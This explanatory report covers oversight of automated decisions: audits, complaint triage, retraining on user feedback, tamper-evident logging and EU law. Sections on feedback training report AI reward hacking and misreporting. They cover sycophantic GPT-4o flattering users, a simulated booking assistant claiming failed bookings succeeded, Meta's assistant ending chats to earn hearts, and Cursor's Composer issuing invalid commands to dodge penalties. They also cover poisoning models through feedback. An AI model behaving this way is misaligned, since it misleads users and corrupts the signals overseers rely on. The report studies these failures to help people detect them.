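When reviewers override fewer decisions, the system may have improved or the reviewers may be missing more errors. To find out which, the organisation needs to have someone else check a random sample of both accepted and overridden decisions, ideally without knowing what the reviewer chose. It also helps to add cases with known errors to the review queue. If reviewers still catch as many of these known errors as before, the system has probably improved. If they catch fewer, the reviewers are more likely the cause.

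### Combining reports with random samples

Random samples are bad at finding rare harms. If auditors find no cases of a particular harm in a random sample of 1,000 of the agency's 100,000 refusals, that harm could still affect up to about 300 people. Suppose a fault affects ten of the 100,000 refusals. A sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing all ten. But if each person affected has a 20% chance of reporting the problem, there is an 89% chance that at least one will.

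Reports can also show which groups to investigate. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) compares each group's share of reports with its share of everyone the system affects. Suppose a group files 1.75 times as many reports as its size would predict. If it files at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual harm as the average, its members must suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). In tests on data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem.

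The result depends on that assumption about reporting, which Dai and colleagues say can't be confirmed from the reports alone. The method can also miss harm to people who rarely complain. For example, a group that is harmed twice as often as average but is half as likely to report it would send no more reports than its size predicts.

An agency should use reports to decide which problems to investigate, then take a random sample of similar cases to find out how common each problem is. If a disabled applicant reports that the software ignored proof of disability, the agency could check a random sample of a few hundred refusals of people who had sent such proof. It should keep these cases separate from its general audit, or weight them, because they would otherwise inflate the estimate of the overall error rate. It also shouldn't remove appealed cases from the general audit. The refusals that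 nobody appealed have an error rate of 5.1%, so an audit of those alone would make the system look better than it is.

Comparing appeals with the audit can also expose a faulty audit. If auditors estimate that at most 1,000 refusals are wrong but reviewers have already overturned 1,200, either the auditors are missing errors or the two counts cover different cases. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the absence of such a conflict doesn't show that the system is accurate. Auditors and appeal reviewers who learned the same mistaken rule would overlook the same errors.

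If the audit is sound, the agency can use it to estimate what share of wrong refusals its appeals correct. With 1,200 successful appeals and between 4,500 and 7,500 wrong refusals, the share is between 16% and 27%. After the agency makes appealing harder, the share falls to between 6% and 11%, while the overturn rate stays at 20.3%.

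## How organisations act on feedback

After an agency learns how often its software wrongly refuses people, its staff still have to decide which complaints to read first and whether to correct one file or the whole system. They also have to decide whether to train the next version on the feedback, although such training can make an AI system worse.

### Triage, step by step

Suppose a disabled applicant tells the benefits agency that its software ignored a medical certificate. The agency could handle the report in seven steps:

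1. Merge duplicates. Staff link the report to any others about the same decision or the same fault, and keep a count of how many people reported it.
2. Rate severity. They ask how bad the harm is, whether it is continuing and whether the agency can undo it. Someone about to lose their home comes before someone who got a rude letter.
3. Route the report. It goes to someone who can reopen the file and, if the software seems to be at fault, to someone who can change it.
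4. Correct the case. The agency pays what it owes without waiting for engineers to find the cause.
5. Look for similar cases. Staff search for other refusals with a medical certificate on file, check a sample and, if the fault is real, reopen all the affected cases.
6. Change the system. Engineers fix the fault, then rerun old cases to see whether the fix works.
7. Tell the person who reported it. The agency explains what it decided, why, and whether it changed anything for others.

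Most people who are wrongly refused may never appeal, so the fifth step is often their only chance of getting the money. Organisations may be tempted to stop after the fourth step because the person who complained is then satisfied.

FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the finance industry, recommends in *Human Feedback Loop for AI Systems* that organisations rank reports by severity, frequency, potential impact and fit with strategic goals. Strategic fit makes sense as a criterion for feature requests, but it shouldn't lower the priority of a report of harm. FINOS also advises organisations to track each report to an outcome and to investigate if the number of reports falls. It says a lasting drop often means that people don't think reporting is worth the effort.

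A company that runs a chatbot might use a rule like this:

> Staff should immediately send any report that mentions death, injury, self-harm, child abuse, or loss of income, housing or medical care to the person on duty, even if it is the only such report. That person may switch off the feature before anyone has confirmed the problem. Staff should group all other reports by topic and review them weekly, starting with the fastest-growing groups.

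Sorting the feedback is the weak point, because users often file dangerous answers under mild headings such as "inaccurate". If ten of a week's 2,000 "minor" reports described serious harm, a reviewer who read 50 at random would miss all ten more than three-quarters of the time. It would be safer to have software search every comment for hints of harm, even if it raised many false alarms, since a person can usually dismiss those quickly.

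### Four responses and the evidence they need

| Response | What it can fix | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse one decision | One person's case | Facts about that case, such as a payslip showing that the income figure was wrong |
| Change instructions or rules | A fault in what the organisation told the system to do | Cases that share a cause, and a test showing that the change fixes them without breaking others |
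| Retrain the model | A fault that remains after the instructions change | Many varied cases with answers that reviewers have confirmed, and separate cases for testing |
| Suspend the system | Harm that is still happening | A credible sign of serious harm, even if nobody knows the cause yet |

An organisation can reverse a decision without first finding a pattern of errors. Michigan thought it had no systemic problem with disability cases, but that had no bearing on whether Marie Noon qualified for Medicaid. But one reversal is rarely enough reason to change a rule that affects everyone.

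Changing a model's instructions is usually quicker than retraining it and easier to undo. The lecturer's team at Saarland University used tutors' comments to revise its learning assistant's instructions. Sometimes the model needs no change. FINOS suggests using low-rated answers to find gaps in a chatbot's source documents, which staff can then fill.

Retraining needs more evidence because it can alter answers that nobody complained about. SE-ML's *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models*, an entry in a catalogue of machine learning practices, recommends retraining only on validated feedback. It favours corrections that are varied, high-confidence or from groups the model serves badly. It also advises recording which version of the model each piece of feedback concerned, because a team could otherwise spend time on a fault it has already fixed.

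Suspending a system requires less proof because the organisation can restart it if the alarm turns out to be false. But suspension can also do harm. A shop loses little by switching off its chatbot for a day, whereas a benefits agency that stopped its software might leave thousands of people unpaid. The agency could instead let the software keep approving applications and hold every refusal until a person has checked it.

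It also helps to agree in advance on what will trigger a pause. HMRC, for example, kept opening new child benefit enquiries for about a month after calls from claimants had begun to surge. Calls increase as more letters go out, so calls per hundred letters would be a better trigger than total calls.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

Retraining a chatbot on people's approval instead of confirmed corrections can reinforce flattery. Typically, a company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the answers more accurate.

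OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how acting on user feedback contributed to a failed update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI made the changes together and called its explanation an early assessment.

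Before OpenAI released the new version of its model, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers. It launched the new version because of the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

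Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy (published in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, which summarises the same reporting, adds that management approved the release to prioritise engagement, and that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy.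 If the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning but gave more weight to the model's popularity.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when trials with users look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

### What models learn from approval

Researchers had warned about this before the update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from simulated users. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use among users who wanted that encouragement. A booking assistant learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because users gave bad ratings when told about an error.

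Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the therapy chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and behaved normally with everyone else. An average rating or a quick check of typical conversations could easily miss this. Adding safety training and using an AI judge to filter the training data each helped only partly, and sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real users would.

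*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on users of Meta's AI assistant. Meta trained a reward model to predict when users would react to a message with a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. Meta then trained three versions of the assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

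| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Small | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Larger | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the assistant learned to end conversations. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase in them amounts to only about 28 more per 100,000 messages, a small gain compared with the 16% drop in helpfulness. The reward model also seemed poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

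Thumbs ratings, a less emotional signal than hearts, can also favour harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. An AI classifier picked out those that could seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they often came to regret, but above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

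The users rated whole conversations without seeing an alternative, so they might have liked a franker answer just as much. The paper also tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts. The model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged the harmful kind of answer.

What a company learns from feedback depends greatly on whom it asks and how. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three collections of human choices between AI answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often because the user was right. The collections differed most when a user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the researchers' AI grader judged invalid. In those cases, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage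 in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values.

Training on user approval isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned from example conversations, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The results suggest that a company needs to test for sycophancy even if it never trains on ratings. They don't show that training on thumbs ratings is safe, because these models learned from prepared datasets rather than live user ratings.

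### A new version every five hours

Some companies now retrain their models on user behaviour almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, uses the rewards to adjust the model, and runs automated tests before releasing it. In a trial with users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

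Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

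Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, and that each attempt becomes a bug report. This is plausible for coding, where people often see quickly that something doesn't work, but less convincing for medical or legal advice, where users may be happy with a wrong answer for months. Even in coding, a security flaw can stay hidden much longer than five hours, and an edit containing one would count as a success for as long as the user kept it.

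### False and coordinated feedback

Some people give dishonest feedback, perhaps to promote a product or to change how a model treats a subject. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), a moderator of an online community liked the idea of letting communities correct a model that detects hate speech. But she warned that some would deliberately give it bad data and label posts by whether they agreed with them.

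A small number of people may be able to distort a model or its ranking through the feedback they give. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public ranking of AI models based on about 100,000 votes and found that strategic votes making up less than 2% of the total could move many models up by two or three places. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could plant false information in a model trained on feedback, and that the change would affect everyone who used the model.

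Companies can limit how much any one account influences training, which stops one person from voting thousands of times. They can also check where feedback comes from, for example whether the account received the answer it is rating and whether many similar reports arrived together from new accounts. But limits on accounts offer little protection if a few votes are enough to change the model. A reviewer should therefore confirm factual corrections against a reliable source before the company retrains on them, and the company should test the new model on subjects that attracted unusual feedback.

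These checks can also flag honest people. Parents wrongly suspected of leaving the UK all called HMRC within a few weeks, and the Slovak association digiQ, which reported posts in an organised way, won most of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe could review. Signs of coordination are a good reason to give feedback less weight in training, but not to ignore it. A company that receives 500 identical complaints can leave them all out of its training data and still investigate one.

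### Training on feedback or keeping it for monitoring

The main argument for training on feedback is that users run into problems developers didn't foresee, such as cultural nuances and rare cases. If a company never learns from users' corrections, the next person may get the same wrong answer. Cursor's results suggest that even indirect signals can improve a product, at least by the measures the company chose.

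According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote after the GPT-4o episode that including thumbs-up data in training at all is risky because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

Training on a signal can also make it less useful as a warning. Before Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in real heart reactions across ten versions. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the scores, alongside other checks, to block bad releases. But once a company trains on the scores, a high score may only mean that the assistant says goodbye more often.

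As a safeguard, organisations could keep some users' ratings out of training and use them only to check the result. This would reveal whether the model had learned quirks of the reward model that real people don't like, but not a weakness that people share. Meta's live users gave the most hearts to the version that said goodbye too much, and OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, so ratings from a separate group of users would probably have favoured both.

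A company also needs to keep some evidence other than user ratings out of training, such as random audits, expert testers' judgements or the results of appeals. It could ask users again a few weeks later, when they know how the advice turned out. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still useful for choosing which conversations to read, and the company can train on the corrections that reviewers confirm.

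An organisation should also save some confirmed failures for testing. OpenAI builds what it calls Production Benchmarks from difficult real conversations, mainly ones its existing models handled badly. Error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use, because OpenAI chose hard cases, but they can show whether a new model handles those cases better. If a shopping assistant recommends a herbal product in place of diabetes tablets, for example, its developers could train it on the corrected answer and save similar questions about heart and thyroid medicines for the test.

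## How feedback is logged and audited

To turn a confirmed failure into a test, a team needs a record of what the user asked, what the system answered and which version was running. It needs the same record to show an outsider that it acted on a complaint. The outsider also needs a reason to trust the record, since the organisation that made the mistake is usually the one that keeps it.

### What to record

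A record of one piece of feedback needs about seven fields. The table shows these fields for the applicant who told a benefits agency that its software had ignored a medical certificate.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can't reconstruct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and system version | Refusal 48213, software version 7.2 | Which decision the person disputed, and whether later versions still have the fault |
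| What the person saw | A copy of the refusal letter, which gave income as the reason | Whether the person knew enough to dispute the right point |
| Judgement and reason | "Wrong. I sent a medical certificate in January" | What the complaint was about, and so whether the agency answered it |
| Time | Complaint 3 March, review opened 2 June, reply 4 June | How long the person waited, and which event came first |
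| Role | Complaint from the applicant, decision by reviewer 17, who can reverse refusals | Whether an affected person, a user or an employee complained, and whether the reviewer had the authority to help |
| Action taken | Refusal reversed, arrears paid, search for similar cases ordered | Whether the complaint changed anything |
| Reply sent | Letter of 4 June explaining the reversal | Whether the person ever learned the outcome |

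The version recorded in the log should cover the system's instructions, settings and source documents as well as the model, because changing any of them can change the answer. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats it as a gap if logs don't identify the version well enough to reproduce a result.

Records of reviewers' decisions need just as much detail. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends recording the reviewer's identity and authority, the information shown to them, their decision, the time and any changes they made. The information shown is easy to leave out, but without it an auditor can't tell whether the reviewer ignored the certificate or the screen never displayed it.

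*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes keeping both the AI's draft and the reviewer's edited version, with an optional marker for whether the reviewer only reworded the decision or replaced it with a different one. Without the marker, the two kinds of edit can look the same in the log.

Adding each new step to the end of a record is also safer than overwriting the last one. A sample record in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) lists a reviewer's steps in diagnosing a faulty machine. The reviewer rejects an argument that doesn't apply to the machine's serial number, adds a note that a new sensor had not fixed the fault, and then approves a different diagnosis, giving a reason each time. An auditor can see how the reviewer reached the decision and at which step they might have gone wrong.

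*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can follow the rules and still be of little use for oversight. *Brain API* (2026) gives an example, comparing two kinds of log on six questions an auditor might ask about an AI agent's request. An auditor could answer only two of them from an ordinary log of verdicts, but all six from a fuller record, including what else the system had considered and whether anyone could reproduce the decision. The researchers chose the questions and designed the fuller record, so its perfect score isn't surprising. Still, someone disputing a decision might well ask the questions that the ordinary log left open.

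### Connecting complaints to approvals

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank customer who follows a chatbot's advice on mortgages, then learns from the bank that the product doesn't suit their income. To investigate, the bank needs technical records of which model, instructions and settings were in use that day. It also needs governance records of who approved the release, for which customers, and whether anyone waived a check. Organisations often scatter this information across engineers' tools, configuration files and emails.

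Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals, waivers and complaints in one log. Each approval or waiver has an entry with an owner, a reason and any limits, such as an end date for a waiver. Each complaint has entries for when someone noticed the problem, who triaged it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what they still have to do. Every entry about the chatbot has the same identification number, so an investigator can list everything that happened to it in order.

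A log like this might have settled whether anyone at OpenAI warned about GPT-4o's sycophancy before its release. It could not have shown why the model flattered people, because Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that such logs establish the order of events but not their causes. They have built a small working version but have not tested whether auditors find it useful.

### Hash chains

An organisation under investigation may be tempted to change its records. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, usually with a hash function. This function turns a record of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing one character of the record produces a completely different hash, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

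In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

Here H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of text end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the agency logs three events, and a manager later changes the second to hide how long the complaint went unread. The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Record after the change | Hash after the change |
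|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: complaint arrives | a41f | Same | a41f |
| 2 | 2 June: reviewer opens the case | 7c09 | 5 March: reviewer opens the case | e2b6 |
| 3 | 4 June: agency replies | 51d8 | Same | 903a |

If the manager changes only the date, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets e2b6 instead of 7c09. If the manager also replaces 7c09 with e2b6, the third entry no longer matches, because the agency calculated 51d8 from 7c09. But if the manager replaces the third hash too, the whole chain matches again, and only someone who kept a copy of 51d8 can tell that anything changed.

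That one copy is enough to protect all three entries. Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that two different logs can end in the same hash only if someone has found two different inputs that the hash function maps to the same output.

### Merkle trees and published hashes

The agency can make its log more trustworthy by publishing the latest hash or giving it to someone it doesn't control. But to check one old complaint against that hash, an auditor would have to recalculate every later link in the chain.

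A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. Take four complaints with the hashes a, b, c and d. The agency combines them in pairs until it has a single hash, called the root:

root = H(H(a || b) || H(c || d))

To prove that the third complaint is in the log, the agency only has to supply d and H(a || b). The person who complained calculates c from their own copy of the record, combines it with the other two hashes and compares the result with the published root. With a million complaints, the agency would have to supply about 20 hashes, and the person would not see anyone else's complaint.

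An agency could send a digitally signed receipt to each person who complains. If the complaint were later lost or deleted, the receipt would show that the agency had received it. Beshane's prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) returns a similar receipt for each request, and the holder can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record and prove that it is in the log.

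The agency could publish the root through a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite). In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) conclude that a hash chain in storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or public log may be better when both sides already trust it. They recommend a blockchain when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. A benefits agency and an advocacy group could probably agree to trust a national audit office, so most feedback systems don't seem to need a blockchain.

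### What a valid chain can miss

If phone staff never log a complaint, the agency's log looks the same as if nobody had called. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an auditor who has only the organisation's own records can never confirm that they are complete, even if every signature and hash is valid. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain on an AI agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. For complaints, the outside log might be a phone company's call records or an advocacy group's list of the appeals it helped people file.

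Entries that were false when written also pass the check. A reviewer can log "called the applicant, no answer" without calling, and the chain will prove only that nobody changed the entry afterwards.

A log can also give a false impression without anyone lying. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) describe compliance software that copies one person's answer to every related question and makes a separate audit entry for each copy. They estimate from the software's design, not from user data, that one answer could support about ten claims of compliance for a company subject to four sets of rules. Complaints software could create the same problem if a reviewer rejected one complaint and the program closed 40 similar ones. The log should then record one human decision and 40 automatic closures.

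The check also fails to detect entries cut from the end, because every hash in the shorter chain still matches. An auditor can detect such a cut only with a later hash or the expected number of entries, although Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain would reveal it. In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge that their own tool's check accepts even an empty log. If the agency published its latest hash every day, nobody could secretly remove entries logged before the last publication, but later entries would still be at risk.

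### When a record counts as saved

A log can also lose its most recent entries by accident. Computers often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk, so a crash can erase a complaint after the person who filed it has received a confirmation.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether AI agents may use particular tools. The system saves each decision before returning it, and doesn't return a decision it can't save. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database or full storage, over 70 runs with 155,946 requests. The log contained every decision that the requesting software received.

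Shaw then set the database to confirm records before writing them to disk and crashed it in five more runs. Seven decisions that had already reached the requesting software disappeared from the log, but every chain still passed its check.

Saving each record to disk before confirming it makes a system much slower. On Beshane's computer, the prototype handled about 27,200 requests a second when it confirmed records before saving them, and about 240 when it saved them first. The median wait rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Shaw's system, which ran on a laptop, could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one organisation while answering 99% of requests within half a second.

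This is fast enough for complaints. The largest platforms in the EU reported 45.3 million complaints with known outcomes for the second half of 2025, an average of about three a second across all of them. Organisations therefore have little excuse for confirming a complaint before they have saved it. The limits matter more for logging an AI system's own decisions, which can be far more numerous. Both sets of measurements come from single machines, and Shaw did not test power cuts.

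An organisation also has to decide what happens when its log is unavailable. Shaw's system can either block an agent's action or let it go ahead and note that a record is missing. A benefits agency could hold back refusals until the log works again, but it should keep accepting complaints, on paper if necessary, and note the gap in the log.

A logged decision may never take effect. In Shaw's fault tests, the log contained decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the deadline. Similarly, a log entry showing that the agency approved a payment doesn't prove that the applicant received the money.

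### What AuditWeave and blockchain anchoring cost

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a free software library that keeps a hash chain and lets a reviewer trace a conclusion back to its evidence. The Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, adds Merkle trees and anchors the log by putting each root on a blockchain. The two teams used different computers, so the times in the table show only the rough scale.

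| | AuditWeave | Agent Flight Recorder with a blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Time to log one event | About 22 microseconds | About 48 microseconds |
| Fee for 100,000 events, with one root per 100 | None | About $2.30 on a cheaper secondary network, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself |
| Finds a change if nobody rebuilt the chain | Yes | Yes |
| Finds a change if somebody rebuilt the chain | No | Yes, for entries covered by a published root |
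| Finds events that nobody logged | No | No |

Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 test logs, and the hash-chain check detected every change. Nakrani points out that this follows from how hash chains work, and explains that deletions break a link or shift later entries. But deleting the last entry does neither, so the test probably didn't include that case. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried edits and deletions at ten positions, and a hash chain alone missed those at the last position. Merkle trees detected them. Only the blockchain detected an operator who kept two versions of the same log to show to different people.

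Publishing fees are small if an organisation doesn't publish often. At the prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, one root a day would cost less than a dollar a year on the cheaper network and about $2,500 on Ethereum. The surrounding work probably costs more. Someone has to keep the original records and proofs, because a lost complaint can't be recovered from a published hash, and someone outside the agency has to notice if it stops publishing.

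A simple hash chain seems sufficient for a few thousand complaints a year if the agency emails the latest hash to its auditor every day. Nakrani lists outside anchoring as future work, but the agency could start sending these emails now.

### Keeping a permanent log private

A complaint may contain a diagnosis, an income or a child's name, and the person who filed it may later ask the agency to delete it. But deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain.

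Bindschaedler and colleagues get around this by encrypting the full records and storing them separately, so that the chain contains only their hashes and a few basic details. An auditor investigating three complaints can get only the keys to those three. To delete a complaint, the agency destroys its key. The chain stays valid because the hash is still there.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, destroying a complaint's key is not enough to delete the complaint. The software derives each complaint's key from a key for the whole batch, so the agency could recreate a destroyed key unless it also destroyed or replaced the batch key. A separate random key for each complaint would be simpler to destroy, but the agency would have more keys to look after. The researchers don't claim that destroying keys satisfies data protection law, and some laws set a minimum time for keeping logs.

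Beshane warns that a hash doesn't hide a field with only a few likely values. If the chain held the hash of a diagnosis, for example, anyone could hash a list of common diagnoses and look for a match. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, then storing the number with the complaint and deleting both together. Kao points out that the length of an entry can also reveal information, since a long one may contain clinical notes or a medical image, and proposes making every entry in the log the same size.

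The log should also use random codes instead of names, and a separate team should keep the list that links the two. The agency can then see that the same person has complained three times, and can still warn them if they are in danger. Even with a code, a rare disease and a date may be enough to identify someone in a small town.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible and recording who views the log. They also write that having logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users, but they leave the details to each organisation.

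To keep managers from using the log to rank reviewers, an organisation could give auditors each reviewer's times under a code and give managers only team totals. Auditors could ask for a name if other evidence, such as poor results on seeded cases, suggested a serious problem. The organisation would then take longer to deal with a reviewer who closes cases without reading them. But reviewers who know their manager is timing them may leave files open to look thorough, which would make their recorded times of little use.

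### Auditing the feedback system

An agency could log every complaint accurately even if its complaints system helped nobody, so auditors also need to test the system itself. Zhao advises them to agree on an exact claim with the organisation before they look at any records. "We take complaints seriously" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that from January to March, under version 3 of its policy, the agency decided every complaint about a refusal within 30 days and sent the person its reasons. They should also agree which records would show whether the claim is true, who writes those records and what would count as a failure.

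**Test reports.** Shaw numbered each request, kept a separate list of the answers, and checked the list against the log and the log against the list. Auditors can use the same method by submitting complaints from invented applicants whom the agency's software will accept but can't pay. The table gives made-up results for 60 such complaints.

| Channel | Sent | In the log | Decided within 30 days | Reply received |
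|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Phone | 20 | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| Post | 20 | 19 | 12 | 12 |

Seven of the phone complaints never reached the log, and checking the hashes would not have revealed this. For another five, nobody told the caller what had been decided. Almost all the letters arrived, but seven then waited too long. Twenty tests per channel can expose serious faults like these but can't rule out rare ones.

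Some test complaints should be difficult to handle, such as one that describes a serious injury under the heading "inaccurate" or one written in poor English. Auditors should also check their own method, as Shaw did with the database setting known to lose records. They could ask a trusted employee to hold back a few test complaints. If the comparison doesn't flag those, it is probably missing real ones too. Reviewers should know that the agency uses test complaints, but not which ones, and auditors should withdraw any that might delay an urgent case.

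Auditors can check whether complaints led to corrections by comparing the complaint log with records that the complaints team doesn't control. A successful appeal should lead to a payment in the finance system, and a confirmed software fault should lead to a new version and a search for similar cases. If an agency paid all 60 people who reported the same fault but never changed the software, auditors would find the payments but no new version. They can also start from the corrections, since one with no matching complaint may mean that a complaint was never logged. Outside auditors need a legal right to these records because organisations may withhold them, as platforms withheld content from dispute bodies.

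**Delays and review times.** An average delay can mislead if it leaves out open complaints. If the agency closes 80 of 100 complaints in an average of ten days and leaves the other 20 open for more than 90 days, it can still report a ten-day average by counting only the closed ones. Auditors should therefore include open cases. They should also measure separately how long people wait for someone to open the complaint, for a decision and for the correction to take effect. Review times can show auditors where to look further. For instance, a reviewer who rejected 40 complaints in the same minute almost certainly closed them in bulk.

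Auditors should reopen a random sample of closed complaints, including rejected ones and those that staff closed as duplicates. Someone who doesn't know the first outcome should decide each case again, then check whether the agency's reply dealt with the complaint. If staff closed a case because the person didn't respond, the auditors should try to contact them, since the agency's letter may never have arrived.

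Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. A single late decision disproves the claim that an agency decided every complaint within 30 days. To support the claim, auditors need good evidence that no complaint is missing from the records. If the records don't contain enough evidence either way, Zhao advises auditors to call the claim undecidable and name the record they needed. Under this approach, auditors also report a lost log as a separate failing, so an agency can't get a clean result by keeping worse records. Zhao has not yet tested the approach in a real audit.

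## What the law requires of human oversight

Auditors, and people who want to challenge a decision, often need records that an organisation would rather not share. The law can require the organisation to keep those records, explain its decisions and have a competent person check them. In the EU, most of these duties come from the AI Act, passed in 2024, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties in July 2026. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, changed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026.

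### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act applies its oversight duties mainly to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets public benefits, screening job applicants, scoring people's credit or grading students. Annex III doesn't list ordinary chatbots or content moderation tools, though chatbot providers have other duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to an AI.

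The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a benefits agency buys its software from a company, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

Article 12 requires providers to build systems that automatically log events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system works. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

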